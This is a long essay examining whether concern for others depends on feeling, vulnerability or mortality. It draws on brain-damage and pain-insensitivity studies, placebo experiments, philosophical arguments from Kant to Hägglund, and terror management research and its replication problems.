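The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, helps to produce emotions and the bodily changes that go with them. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people who had suffered damage to it as adults. Their intelligence was generally normal, and earlier research suggests that people with this kind of damage still know social and moral rules. But their skin did not respond normally to disturbing pictures, and a clinician rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people, using 50 scenarios:

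| Kind of scenario | Number | Example | How the six patients answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | | Much like the others |
| Moral, less emotional | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | Much like the others |
| Moral, emotional, easy | 8 | Abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All said no, like nearly everyone else |
| Moral, emotional, hard | 13 | Smothering one's baby to save several people | Said yes more often than the others |

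On the hard scenarios, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If a healthy person had a 20% chance of saying yes, a patient's would be about 54%. The 4.7 figure is a rough estimate because there were only six patients, and the difference was only just statistically reliable.

Koenigs and colleagues think the patients relied on rules they still knew, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. No rule recommends abandoning a baby for convenience, so knowing the rules is enough to reject it. When the rules conflict, most people also feel a strong aversion to smothering a child, which the patients may not have felt.

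The neurologist Antonio Damasio, who co-wrote the paper, explains such cases by what he calls somatic markers. These are bodily reactions that people have learned to associate with a kind of option and that steer them towards or away from it, often before they have thought it through. His group's main evidence comes from a card game in which some decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Healthy players begin to sweat slightly before they reach for a bad deck, and they learn to avoid those decks. People with this brain damage don't sweat in advance, and they keep choosing the bad decks.

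The scenarios are weaker evidence about judgement than the paper's title implies. Each one ended with a question like "Would you … in order to …?", which asks what a person would do, not whether it would be right. Sacrificing one person to save several is also not obviously a mistake. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* provides better evidence of impaired judgement. It reports that such patients judge attempted and accidental harms mostly by their outcome and neglect what the person intended.

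The clinician's ratings are better evidence about concern than the dilemmas are, because the clinician drew on interviews and on what relatives had seen at home. These six people had grown up with normal brains, so they had presumably learned to care about others in the usual way. When they lost much of their emotional response, they also lost much of their empathy and guilt. This is the best evidence here that people need feeling to have concern, and not only to learn it. It isn't evidence about vulnerability, because brain damage doesn't make people less vulnerable to injury.

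Damage in infancy has worse effects. In 1999, Damasio's group described two young adults, a woman hit by a vehicle at 15 months and a man operated on for a brain tumour at three months. Both had normal intelligence, devoted parents, and siblings who behaved normally. Both stole, lied, attacked people and showed no remorse, and the woman was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. Given moral dilemmas, they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds often do. People who suffer this damage as adults can usually still explain what is wrong with an act, and they seldom steal or attack anyone.

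Two people can't establish much, but a later study fits the pattern. As the University of Iowa reports in *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014), it compared people whose damage to this region occurred before adulthood with people whose damage came later. Those with early damage were more willing to endorse selfish acts such as harming an annoying boss, and those with damage from before the age of five were the most willing. But when asked whether to lie to save other people from injury, they answered like everyone else. The researchers concluded that these patients appreciate other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own.

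A child may need feeling to learn moral judgement as well as concern. When a boy grabs a toy, he sees the other child cry and hears an angry parent, but he learns from this only if he finds it unpleasant. The original claim that a being could judge morally even if nothing could hurt it may therefore go too far, at least if that being had to learn as children do. Language models evidently learn differently, since they learn moral verdicts from text.

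The two young adults also neglected their own interests. One ran up large debts, the other repeatedly put herself in danger, and neither could make plans. So they were largely unmoved by their own future as well as by other people's suffering.

### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can break a bone without it hurting, so studying them can help show whether people must have felt pain to care about it in others. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger et al., 2006) reports that these patients rated painful situations described in words much as other people did, and were about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched video clips of painful events in which the victim showed no visible or audible reaction, they rated the events as less painful than other people did, though their ratings varied widely, and found them less upsetting.

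Among the patients, those who scored higher on emotional empathy also saw more pain in others, but there was no such link in the comparison group. A likely explanation is that most people know at once what a finger in a car door feels like, whereas someone who has never felt pain has to make an effort to imagine it, and those who care more make more effort. If so, these patients' concern partly explains why they recognise the pain, and isn't a result of recognising it.

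In 2009, Danziger's group scanned patients' brains while they watched others in pain. *Walking a fine line* reports that the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex responded, as they do in most people. This response may not be a form of shared pain, even though both regions also respond when people feel pain themselves. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions the possibility that they respond to anything important, painful or not. The patients' empathy scores also correlated with activity in areas that people use to take someone else's perspective. According to the British Psychological Society, this may be how the patients make up for what they can't feel.

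*The Anatomy of Suffering* describes these patients' empathic pain as blunted. That description fits their responses to the clips without a reaction, but it fits their responses to the faces much less well. Everyone sometimes has to understand a kind of pain they have never felt. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher who was not involved in the work, asked Science News how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how a person can feel for a dog that has hurt its tail.

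Patients who feel no pain still know fear, grief and loneliness, and may use these to understand pain. They therefore show that someone can care about a kind of suffering they have never felt, but not that a being that had never suffered could care. They also show that vulnerability doesn't depend on feeling pain, since they get no warning of a burn or a fracture and so are more easily injured than other people. If concern came only from the danger of injury, we would expect these patients to have more of it.

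### Pills that only seem to kill pain

If shared feeling sustains concern, then dulling a person's own pain should make them care less about someone else's. In 2015, Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and others in Vienna reported something like this. They gave people an inert pill and told them it was a powerful painkiller. Those it worked on felt less pain from electric shocks and reported less empathy for another person receiving them. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own painkilling chemicals, abolished both effects. This suggests that feeling pain and empathising with it share some mechanisms. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) point out that the placebo studies they rely on all come from their own laboratory and need independent replication. A group in Beijing, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), did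 find in *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* that a placebo reduced activity in part of the insula while people looked at pictures of others in pain.

The Vienna laboratory then tested whether people under a placebo also help less. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, gave 45 people the pill and compared them with 45 who got nothing. Each participant believed that a stranger was about to receive six painful shocks, and could reduce the number by between one and five by squeezing a handle hard. (The stranger worked for the researchers and received none.)

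The pill reduced the participants' own pain but did not reliably reduce their empathy, so the laboratory that had reported the earlier result did not reproduce it. The placebo group chose to help less often only when their effort would spare the stranger a single shock, and they squeezed very slightly less hard. Across all 90 people, how often someone helped had a correlation of 0.22 with how unpleasant they found the stranger's pain, and practically none (0.03) with how much their own shocks hurt.

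In the 2026 study, Braunstein and colleagues gave naltrexone by itself to 35 people, expecting it to increase both pain and empathy. Instead, the participants felt less pain and found it less unpleasant to watch someone else in pain, though their estimates of how much the other person hurt did not reliably change. This fits the idea that pain and empathy rise and fall together, but the theory had predicted increases, so the result supports it only modestly.

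A person's present sensitivity to pain therefore has at most a small influence on concern. These experiments provide little evidence about the role of pain in learning concern, because all the participants had felt pain since childhood. More suffering doesn't reliably produce more concern either. People with spinal cord injuries score lower than healthy people on empathic concern, and according to *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, those in chronic pain are less inclined to respond helpfully to others. Losing sensation may contribute to this, but so may the pain itself, since even a bad toothache leaves little attention for other people.

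### Autism, duty and the case against empathy

In 2002, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared autism and psychopathy to argue that moral concern doesn't depend on shared feeling. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others feel or to imagine themselves in another person's place, yet many are highly conscientious and are upset to learn that they have hurt someone. People with psychopathy can often read others well enough to exploit them, but don't treat another person's pain as a reason to stop. Kennett concluded that the essential thing is to be moved by reasons. This view also fits the fact that people with psychopathy often neglect their own long-term interests, as the two young adults with early brain damage did.

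The usual objection is that "empathy" covers both working out what someone feels and being affected by it. Autistic people mainly have trouble working out what others feel, and many respond strongly once they know that someone is in distress. The difficulty is partly mutual, since other people often misread them too. Kennett's comparison therefore counts against the idea that concern comes from skill at reading minds, but leaves open whether it comes from being affected by what others feel. The philosopher Victoria McGeer added that a passion for order and fairness, which she thought motivates many autistic people, is also a feeling.

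Kennett was defending Immanuel Kant's view that moral requirements apply to every rational being, whatever it feels. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant described a generous man who loses all his sympathy to grief but still makes himself help others out of duty. Kant thought the man's kindness had true moral worth only once he acted this way. He also described someone cold by nature, perhaps because he bears his own sufferings so patiently that he expects everyone else to do the same. Of Kant's human examples, this man is about the closest to a being that nothing can hurt, and Kant thought he too could do good from duty.

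It isn't clear that a man who helps others only out of duty cares about them for their own sake. In 1976, the philosopher Michael Stocker imagined a hospital patient who thanks a friend for visiting and gradually realises that the friend came only out of duty. Most people would be disappointed. A Kantian can reply that the friend acts for the patient's sake because he owes the duty to the patient, but the friend still seems to lack the affection the patient wanted.

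Kant's own argument for helping others also relies on need. He held that nobody can consistently want a world in which people never help one another, because everyone will sometimes need help. A being that could never need anything could consistently want such a world, so this argument gives it no reason to help. Kant also thought that people act from duty through respect for the moral law, which he considered a feeling that only finite beings with senses can have. He advised people not to avoid sickrooms, since sympathy can lead them to do what the thought of duty alone might not. So Kant gives feeling a role in acting well, even though he denies that it is the source of moral requirements.

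In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that feeling what others feel is a poor guide to helping them. We empathise more with people who are attractive, nearby or similar to ourselves, and our empathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, because nobody can feel the pain of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly. In one experiment he discusses, people asked to imagine a sick girl's feelings were much more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed treatment more. Empathy can also get in the way of helping. For example, a parent can better comfort a child who is terrified of a barking dog if the parent isn't terrified too.

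But Bloom still sees a role for feeling. He recommends compassion, which involves wishing others well and wanting to help them, and he says that reason needs some such motive to start from. He and Kennett both give good reasons to think that one can care about people without sharing their feelings, but neither describes anyone who cares and has no feelings at all.

### Dependence

Philosophers who write about dependence start from the fact that people need one another. This could explain why people need morality, as house fires explain why towns need firefighters, or it could explain how people are able to be moral. These are different explanations, because house fires don't explain how firefighters are able to put them out.

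Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) explains why people need morality and partly explains how they become able to be moral. MacIntyre complained that moral philosophers usually write as if everyone were a healthy adult, when all of us begin life helpless and most of us will be ill or frail again. People can't live well unless others help them for as long as they need it, including others who will never get anything back. So a community needs virtues such as generosity and the ability to accept help with good grace. He also argued that children need adults to look after them and correct them, without calculating what they will get in return, in order to learn to stand back from their desires and ask whether those desires are good. Children learn this from the care they receive rather than from being vulnerable, since a neglected child is at least as vulnerable as a loved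 one and doesn't learn it nearly as well.

Care ethics puts even more weight on need. According to *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), its basic idea is that people have obligations because some can harm others and know they can. The paper also describes three sources of vulnerability that Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds distinguish. Inherent vulnerability is part of being human and includes hunger, illness and dependence on care. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as poverty or bereavement. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from things meant to help, as when a care home leaves its residents less able to look after themselves.

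In all three cases, the vulnerability that creates the obligation belongs to the person who needs care. If a doctor suddenly became invulnerable, her bleeding patient would still have just as strong a claim on her. Care ethics explains well what there is to be concerned about, but this part of it doesn't show that the person who is concerned must also be vulnerable. A defender could say that only someone who has needed care will notice when others need it. This repeats the claim about learning, and the people who recognise pain they have never felt are evidence against its strictest form.

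The philosopher Patricia Churchland (2015), in *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values*, names four brain processes that morality depends on: caring, learning local practices, recognising what others feel and want, and solving social problems. On her account, caring rests on hormones and brain circuits that evolved along with parental care. Mammals already had systems that made them avoid pain and look after themselves. Their young are born helpless, and evolution extended these systems so that a baby's cries distress its mother much as threats to herself do. In some species, caring then spread to mates, relatives and friends.

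Vulnerability plays two roles in Churchland's account. The helplessness of the young gave parents who cared for them an advantage, and that care drew on the parents' own capacity to suffer. But vulnerability isn't sufficient for caring, because many vulnerable animals never evolved to care for their young. A sea turtle is as mortal as a cow, but she buries her eggs on a beach and swims away. Churchland's history doesn't prove that vulnerability is necessary either, because it describes how caring arose in mammals, not every way it could arise.

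This account suggests why the original claim seems so hard to deny. It holds that caring about a child partly means being open to distress when something happens to the child. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar point in 1982, when he wrote that people who care about something make themselves vulnerable to losing it. If that is right, a being that nothing could hurt in any way could not care about anyone, because caring would make it possible for the being to be hurt. But then the vulnerability comes from the caring and needn't have been there first.

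## Arguments that only a mortal being can value anything

Several philosophers have argued that a being who lived for ever would value nothing, or nothing we would recognise. This is a stronger claim than that caring makes us vulnerable, since anyone who cares about a child can be hurt by what happens to the child, but it doesn't follow that they can die. These philosophers don't all mean the same thing by mortality.

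### Four senses of mortality

"Mortal" can mean that a being is able to die, that it knows it will die, that its time is limited, or that it faces losses it can't undo. All four are true of most adults, but each can be true without the others.

A sea anemone can die, but it doesn't seem to age, so it has no fixed lifespan, and it has no idea of death. Apart from its life it has little to lose, since it can regrow a tentacle. A man who drinks an elixir of immortality without realizing it still expects to be dead by ninety, so he makes a will and hurries to finish his memoirs. He can't know that he will die, because it isn't true, but believing it affects him in the same way as knowing it would. An immortal chess player has limited time when she plays with a clock, though she can play again tomorrow. An immortal poet who burns the only copy of a poem, and can't remember it, has lost it for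 good.

Even a being that can die doesn't have to die eventually. Suppose an unageing creature has a 10% chance of dying in each century. Its chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and over a long enough time this chance shrinks towards zero. But if the creature keeps getting safer, so that the risk halves every century, its chance of never dying is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

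An episode of the podcast Mortality Matters discusses the philosopher John Martin Fischer's book on immortality. Fischer defends a life that medicine could extend indefinitely but an accident could still end.

Four invented beings will help to test the arguments:

- An immortal who can be injured. She feels pain and can lose a hand, but nothing kills her.
- An immortal whose friends die. Nothing can damage her body, but everyone she loves is mortal.
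- A mortal who doesn't know it. She grew up where nobody mentions death, and will die at seventy.
- A being that a machine can restore from a copy. The machine records it every night, and if something destroys it, rebuilds it from the latest record, so it loses a day at most.

Some philosophers would say the rebuilt being is a duplicate and the original has died. If so, the original was as mortal as anyone, so the example tests the arguments only if the original survives the rebuilding.

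### Heidegger on facing one's own death

In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger used "care" as a name for the basic structure of human existence. It includes indifference as well as kindness, because even an indifferent person has a life to lead and takes some attitude to it. His argument about death goes roughly like this:

1. People understand themselves through possibilities they take up, such as being a teacher or a parent, and how their own lives go is an issue for them.
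2. Death is the possibility of having no possibilities left. It is certain, it may come at any time, and nobody can take it over for anyone else.
3. People mostly avoid this thought by treating death as something that happens to everyone some day, and they live as "one" lives.
4. Someone who faces their own death sees that no role is guaranteed, and that they have to take responsibility for the one they have.
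5. So a person has to face death to live a life that is fully their own.

This conclusion is about owning one's life, which even a torturer could do. Heidegger thought that facing death could also free someone to help others lead their own lives instead of taking over for them. But he treated involvement with other people as part of everyone's existence, including that of people who never face death.

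The mortal who doesn't know she will die is a problem for the third premise, because she has no thought of death to avoid. Heidegger would probably say that everyone lives with some dim sense of death, but that claim is hard to test. The immortal who can be injured is a problem for the second premise. William Blattner and some other interpreters think that by "death" Heidegger meant a condition in which a person can no longer be anyone in particular, as in a severe depression. An immortal pianist who lost her hands, or a restored being whose way of life had collapsed, could be in that condition. If these interpreters are right, the argument doesn't require life to end.

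Emmanuel Levinas, who had studied with Heidegger, objected that in ethics another person's death matters before one's own. An immortal being whose friends die could fully accept this view.

### Jonas on the burden and the blessing

Hans Jonas, another former student of Heidegger's, thought death had mattered long before anyone knew about it. Jonas (2009), in *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade*, the Portuguese translation of a lecture he gave in 1991, describes the fact that we *can* die as a burden and the fact that we *must* die as a blessing. His argument about the burden starts from metabolism:

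1. A stone continues to exist just by being there, but an organism exists only as long as it keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings.
2. That exchange can fail at any moment, so organisms have needs, and the possibility of death is part of what they are.
3. By clinging to its life, an organism affirms the value of that life, and a being can cling only to what something could take away.
4. Organisms came to feel, and nothing can be worthwhile unless something feels it.
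5. So value entered an indifferent universe through beings that could die.

Jonas admits that this is speculation. He suspects that there has been more suffering than joy in the world, but he thinks almost all of those who suffer, whose votes he counts double, still want to go on feeling.

The third premise is plausible about clinging, but valuing involves more than clinging. Someone can love a song without fear of losing it. The immortal who can be injured feels pleasure and pain, so her life can have value by Jonas's own standard of feeling, though nothing can end it. The immortal whose friends die feels grief. Jonas could answer that such beings would never have existed, because feeling developed in creatures that had to keep themselves alive. That may be how it happened on Earth, but it would explain where feeling came from, not what a being needs to keep having it. The restored being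 is a milder problem for him, since it still gets hungry and has to eat, though failing to eat would no longer end its existence. The mortal who doesn't know it is mortal is no problem for him, because his argument also applies to mice, which presumably don't know they will die.

Affirming one's own life is different from caring about someone else's. Even a bacterium has a metabolism, so metabolism alone doesn't explain concern for others. Jonas (1996), in *Mortality and Morality*, comes closer to explaining it by tracing our responsibility for humanity's future to our mortality. But an immortal guardian would have the same reason to protect humanity, because humanity could still die out.

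Jonas calls death a blessing for quite different reasons. He argues that humanity needs newcomers who see the world with fresh eyes, which he calls "natality", a word he takes from Hannah Arendt, and that the old have to make room for them. He also thinks an endless life would be bad for the person living it. Because memory is finite, that person would have to either lose their past, and with it their identity, or live in the past without a real present. Jonas, then in his late eighties, says the art he had grown old with could still move him, but contemporary art had become foreign to him.

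The restored being could escape an overfull memory by going back to an old copy, but it would lose everything since then, which is the loss Jonas describes. He may be right that living for ever isn't worth that loss. But he still loved the old pictures, so his own example doesn't suggest that a long life stops people from valuing things. He also calls death a blessing only for those who have lived a full life, and thinks civilisation has a duty to fight early death everywhere.

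### Williams on boredom

Bernard Williams had published a related dilemma in 1973. He took it from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who is 342 and has been kept at the age of 42 for three centuries by an elixir. She has become cold and bored, and she refuses another dose and dies.

1. Death is usually bad because it frustrates categorical desires, which give someone a reason to go on living. The desire to finish a novel is one. The desire to have a toothache treated isn't, because it matters only if one is going to be alive anyway.
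2. An endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it is still the one who wanted it, and if it suits the aims they have now.
3. If their character stays much the same, everything that could interest such a person will eventually have happened, and their categorical desires will run out.
4. If their character keeps changing, they have no reason now to want the later life.
5. So nobody has good reason to want to live for ever.

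Even if all of this is right, Elina valued things for a long time. Williams's argument is about how long valuing can last, and some mortals lose interest in life at fifty.

Most critics attack the claim that desires run out. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises Fischer's 1994 reply that some pleasures exhaust themselves, but others can be repeated if they are spaced out. A person who would soon be sick of their favourite meal if they ate it every night may enjoy it indefinitely if they have it once a month. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) adds the desire for knowledge, with the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and may never finish. Williams might accept that some pleasures are repeatable but deny that this answers his argument, since looking forward to dinner makes life pleasant without being a reason to stay alive.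 The scientist is a better answer to him, because wanting to make a discovery could be such a reason.

Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion. A few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This is a sensible reason to decline immortality, but it implies that an immortal could go on valuing things.

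*Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) separates desires about oneself, such as wanting a biscuit, from desires about other people, such as wanting one's child to enjoy a biscuit. The immortal whose friends die may have heard every kind of joke, but each new friend has problems that she hasn't helped with before, so it is less obvious that her desires must run out. After centuries of funerals, grief might make her stop caring, but there would still be things left to care about. The restored being gives another reason to doubt that desires must run out. If the machine rebuilt it from a copy made before it got bored, it would have its old desires back without any change of character, though it would have forgotten satisfying them.

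### Nussbaum on the virtues of the gods

However entertaining their lives were, immortals might still lack something important. Martha Nussbaum argued in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994) that removing death would "bring about the death of value as we know it". Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, went through her examples and asked what would be left:

| | Why Nussbaum thought it depended on death | What Fischer thought would remain |
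|---|---|---|
| Courage | It is a way of acting in the face of death | The risk of terrible pain, disfigurement, ruin and separation from loved ones |
| Justice | It shares out food and other things people need to live | People could still lack a decent standard of living |
| Parenthood | Children need parents in order to survive | Children could still suffer physical and psychological damage |
| Dedication | People have only so many chances | Failure would still hurt, and the hurt could last indefinitely |

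She also argued that moderation matters because excess can make people ill and eventually kill them, but illness would be a reason for moderation even if it were never fatal. Fischer's most lighthearted example is an immortal philosopher at a conference who has to admit publishing only one paper in the *Journal of Philosophy* in a very long life.

The immortal who can be injured casts doubt on the link between courage and death. Nussbaum had allowed for such a case in an earlier book, *The Fragility of Goodness*, which First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes as saying that courage requires "the risk of death or of serious damage". The man who drank the elixir by mistake casts further doubt on it. If he runs into a burning house to save a neighbour, believing that he may die, he is as brave as any mortal, though the fire couldn't have killed him. The mortal who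 doesn't know she can die could do the same thing without showing any courage in the face of death. So this kind of courage seems to depend on what people believe about the danger. The restored being can be brave too, because it risks a lot of pain and the loss of a day's memories, though it risks less than a mortal does.

Nussbaum modeled a life without death on Homer's gods, whose relationships she found optional and playful. But in the *Iliad*, the immortal sea goddess Thetis grieves in advance for her mortal son Achilles, who will die young. Aphrodite goes onto the battlefield to rescue her son Aeneas and carries him until a spear cuts her wrist and she screams and drops him. These immortal mothers' care matters because their sons can be hurt and die, which is a problem for the claim about parenthood.

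Nussbaum could defend her argument by stressing the phrase "value as we know it", since immortals' values would surely differ somewhat from ours. Fischer doubts that they would differ so much that we couldn't recognise them. Nussbaum later gave up the argument in an essay published in 2013, accepting that beings who never died could still face pain and struggle.

### Scheffler on scarce time

Dedication is the hardest of Nussbaum's examples to explain without death, and Samuel Scheffler built a separate argument on limited time. In an interview, 3:16 AM's *death afterlife justice and value*, he says that both the fact of death and our knowledge of it shape our values, because we live under "extreme temporal scarcity". John Templeton Foundation's *The legacy paradox* compares this with John Rawls's view that questions of justice arise only when goods are moderately scarce. The argument can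 be put in four steps:

1. To value something is partly to give it priority over other things.
2. People need priorities because they can't do everything.
3. They can't do everything because they will die.
4. So a being that would never die would have no need for priorities, and wouldn't value things as we do.

The third step is too strong. An immortal still has only 24 hours today. If two of her friends are in hospital in different cities tonight, she has to choose which one to visit, so the immortal whose friends die needs priorities. The immortal who can be injured needs them too, if she has one good hand and two people to pull out of a river. The restored being can't go back to its sister's wedding. The mortal who doesn't know she is mortal has limited time but may put everything off, which supports Scheffler's view that knowing we will die matters as well as the fact that we will.

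Scheffler could reply that most of these deadlines come from other people's mortality, and that if nobody could die, nearly everything could wait. Much of it could wait, but a child with an earache would still want help now, and an eternity of good health later would not justify leaving her in pain tonight.

Another of Scheffler's arguments suggests that one's own death matters less. He imagines people who will live out a normal life but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most of them would lose heart in much of what they do, from cancer research to having children. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, he concludes that our confidence in our values depends far more on other people surviving us than on our own survival, though he still thinks we need to die to keep that confidence. But as the philosopher Mark Johnston notes in Boston Review's *Death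 and the Afterlife*, being demoralised by the end of humanity makes sense whatever one feels about one's own death. An immortal who was about to lose everyone else would have at least as much reason for despair.

### Hägglund on the risk of loss

Martin Hägglund's *This Life* (2019) deals most directly with caring. He calls devotion to people and projects that can be lost "secular faith". According to Prospect's *The curious religiosity of Martin Hägglund's secularism*, he thinks all genuine care for others must rest on it. He includes the care that religious people feel. Church Life Journal's *Hägglund's Defense of Faust* mentions his discussion of Martin Luther's grief for his daughter. Luther believed in heaven, but Hägglund thinks such grief shows that love for someone they can lose is what really moves people.

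1. To care about someone is to want them to live and do well, and to be ready to act on that.
2. This makes sense only if they could be lost or could fare badly.
3. In an endless life, one could lose neither one's own life nor anything one loved.
4. So in an endless life, nobody could care about anything.

The example of the immortal whose friends die shows that the third step combines losing what one cares about with losing one's own life. She cannot die, but she can lose everyone she loves. On Hägglund's view, as the Sydney Review of Books explains it, anything that matters must be something one may lose, and her friends meet that condition. To exclude her, he needs the further claim that only someone who can die can care about anything. He sometimes writes as if this were true. Public Books' *Whose Life?* quotes him as saying that we can ask what to do with our lives only in light of "the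 apprehension that we will die."

His reason seems to be that a commitment must put the person who makes it at stake. But an immortal can be at stake without being able to die. If she promises to sit with a dying friend and goes to a party instead, she has failed as a friend, and she can't keep that promise later, however long she lives. Similarly, restoring a being from a copy made the night before wouldn't bring back a friend it had neglected.

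The second step is also open to doubt. If a friend's happiness became completely secure, we would have nothing left to do for him and no reason to worry, but we could still be delighted for him, and that is surely part of caring. Hägglund could reply that this delight is left over from when the friend's happiness was at risk. Perhaps it is, but people also love things that were never at risk, such as the prime numbers.

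The claim that only a being who knows it will die can value anything has the clearest evidence against it, which comes from young children. They begin to comfort people in distress in their second year, several years before most of them understand that everybody dies. A toddler who brings her blanket to a crying baby seems to care about the baby, although her concern is limited and adults who know about death may care in ways that she can't.

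### Does concern require one's own death?

A general objection to all these arguments is that finite projects and other people's losses provide all the stakes that anyone needs. A manuscript can burn, a marriage can fail, and a friend can fall ill even if the person who cares about them is immortal. Defenders can answer that these stakes still depend on somebody being mortal, and that life in a world without death would be as trivial as it is for Homer's gods. But locking an immortal child in a cellar for a hundred years would be terrible even if nobody ever died, because the child would lose a hundred years of sunlight and company.

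Suppose a nurse learns that she has become immortal. The arguments of Williams, Nussbaum and Scheffler could all be right, but they give us no reason to expect her to stop caring that day whether her patient is in pain. Williams predicts that she will be bored in a few centuries. Nussbaum's original argument implies that she can no longer risk her life for anyone, and Scheffler's implies that she will feel less pressure to decide what to do with it.

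The arguments make a reasonable case that death gives people urgency, a particular kind of courage, and a reason to take charge of their own lives. None of them establishes that concern for others requires one's own death. Hägglund comes closest, but his argument about concern depends on what can happen to the person one cares about. An immortal might find it hard to imagine what a frightened, dying friend was going through, as people who have never felt pain have to work to imagine it, but she could make the effort because she cared. Knowing about death may also make people care more than they otherwise would, but that needs to be tested by experiment.

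## Whether thinking about death makes people more moral

Since the late 1980s, psychologists have reminded thousands of people that they will die and compared what they did next with what other people did. Most of these experiments test terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. As Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989) explain it in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory*, the theory goes roughly like this:

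1. People are intelligent enough to know that they will die, and this knowledge could overwhelm them with terror.
2. They keep the terror down by sharing a view of the world in which good people are safe, live on after death or leave something lasting behind.
3. This protects only those who believe in the view and think they are living up to its standards.
4. Belief depends on agreement, so people who break the standards threaten it and people who keep them support it.
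5. So someone who has just thought about death should be harsher towards people who violate their values and kinder towards people who uphold them.

Thinking about death should also make people try harder to live up to their own values. Whether that makes them more moral depends on what those values are. The same reminder of death could lead one person to give to a hospital and another to persecute heretics.

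### Setting bail

In Rosenblatt and colleagues' first experiment, 22 municipal judges set bail in an invented case of a woman accused of prostitution. Half of them first wrote about what would happen to them as they died and how the thought made them feel. Those judges set bail at $455 on average, and the others at $50. The published statistics imply a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary). That is a large effect, but the estimate is very imprecise because there were so few judges.

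Four further experiments used students:

| Participants | Decision | After writing about death | Without writing about death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 students with the strongest views on prostitution | Bail | $283 | $132 |
| 32 students | Bail | $438 | $134 |
| The same 32 students | Reward for a woman who reported a violent mugger | $3,476 | $1,112 |
| 83 students | Bail | $538 | $102 |
| 36 students | Bail | $474 | $220 after writing about food, $290 after no writing |

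The reward matters to the theory because a bad mood might make people punitive but would be unlikely to make them generous. The reminder also didn't change how students felt about ordinary pleasures and annoyances, or measurably affect their pulse or sweating.

In the experiment with 51 students, the reminder raised bail from $78 to $414 among those who disapproved of prostitution. It made little difference to the rest, as the theory predicts. But in the experiment with 83 students, even those with relatively favourable attitudes set bail at $454 after the reminder and $98 without it. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that this group was slightly more disapproving overall. The effect is also suspiciously large. The statistics for the 83 students imply a difference of about 2.4 standard deviations, more than the difference in height between men and women.

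Even if we take the results at face value, the judges' decisions didn't become morally better. One purpose of bail is to make sure a defendant comes back to court, and according to the case papers, this woman had never missed an appearance. Thinking about their own deaths gave the judges no new reason to doubt she would come back.

### Generosity towards some people

In 2002, the psychologist Eva Jonas and her colleagues reported a kinder result, that Americans gave more to a charity after a reminder of death (recounted in Pacific Standard's *From Humbug! to Humble*). They called it the Scrooge effect, after the miser in Charles Dickens's story who becomes generous when a ghost shows him his own grave. In this small experiment, students could donate out of $1.50 they had just earned, and the reminder increased giving to an American charity but not to a foreign one.

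In a later paper, *Generosity, greed, norms, and death* (2013), Jonas, Sullivan and Greenberg report that reminders of death led Americans to give less to foreign charities, unless something had first made them think of generosity as a standard to live up to. They argue that many cultures value both generosity and wealth, so a reminder of death can encourage either, depending on which value is on someone's mind. *The self-protective altruist* (2008) tested the prediction that reminders make people less helpful if helping would itself make them think about death, by comparing giving money to charity with supporting organ donation.

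*Sympathy for the Devil* (Greenberg, Schimel and colleagues, 2001) reports the clearest case of an effect that isn't morally good. After a reminder of death, White participants reacted more favourably to a White person who expressed racial pride or favouritism. The theory explains this and the larger gift to the American charity in the same way, as people supporting a group they belong to.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

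In 2010, Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher combined 277 experiments on reminders of death. The average effect was a correlation of 0.35, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. If that estimate were accurate, the effect would be among the more dependable ones in social psychology.

But an average of published experiments is too high if researchers tend to publish the ones that worked. The critical blog Replication Index points out that hardly any of the effects in this literature are below zero, though most of the samples were small. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations and each experiment compared two groups of 20 people, about a quarter of the experiments should come out in the wrong direction by chance. If almost none do, either the true effect is much larger or many disappointing results are missing.

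*Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* examined 64 results from experiments that combined a reminder of death with a reminder of a social norm. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations. The paper also found signs that researchers had left out unwelcome results or chosen the analyses that gave the most favorable results, and correcting for this reduced the estimates.

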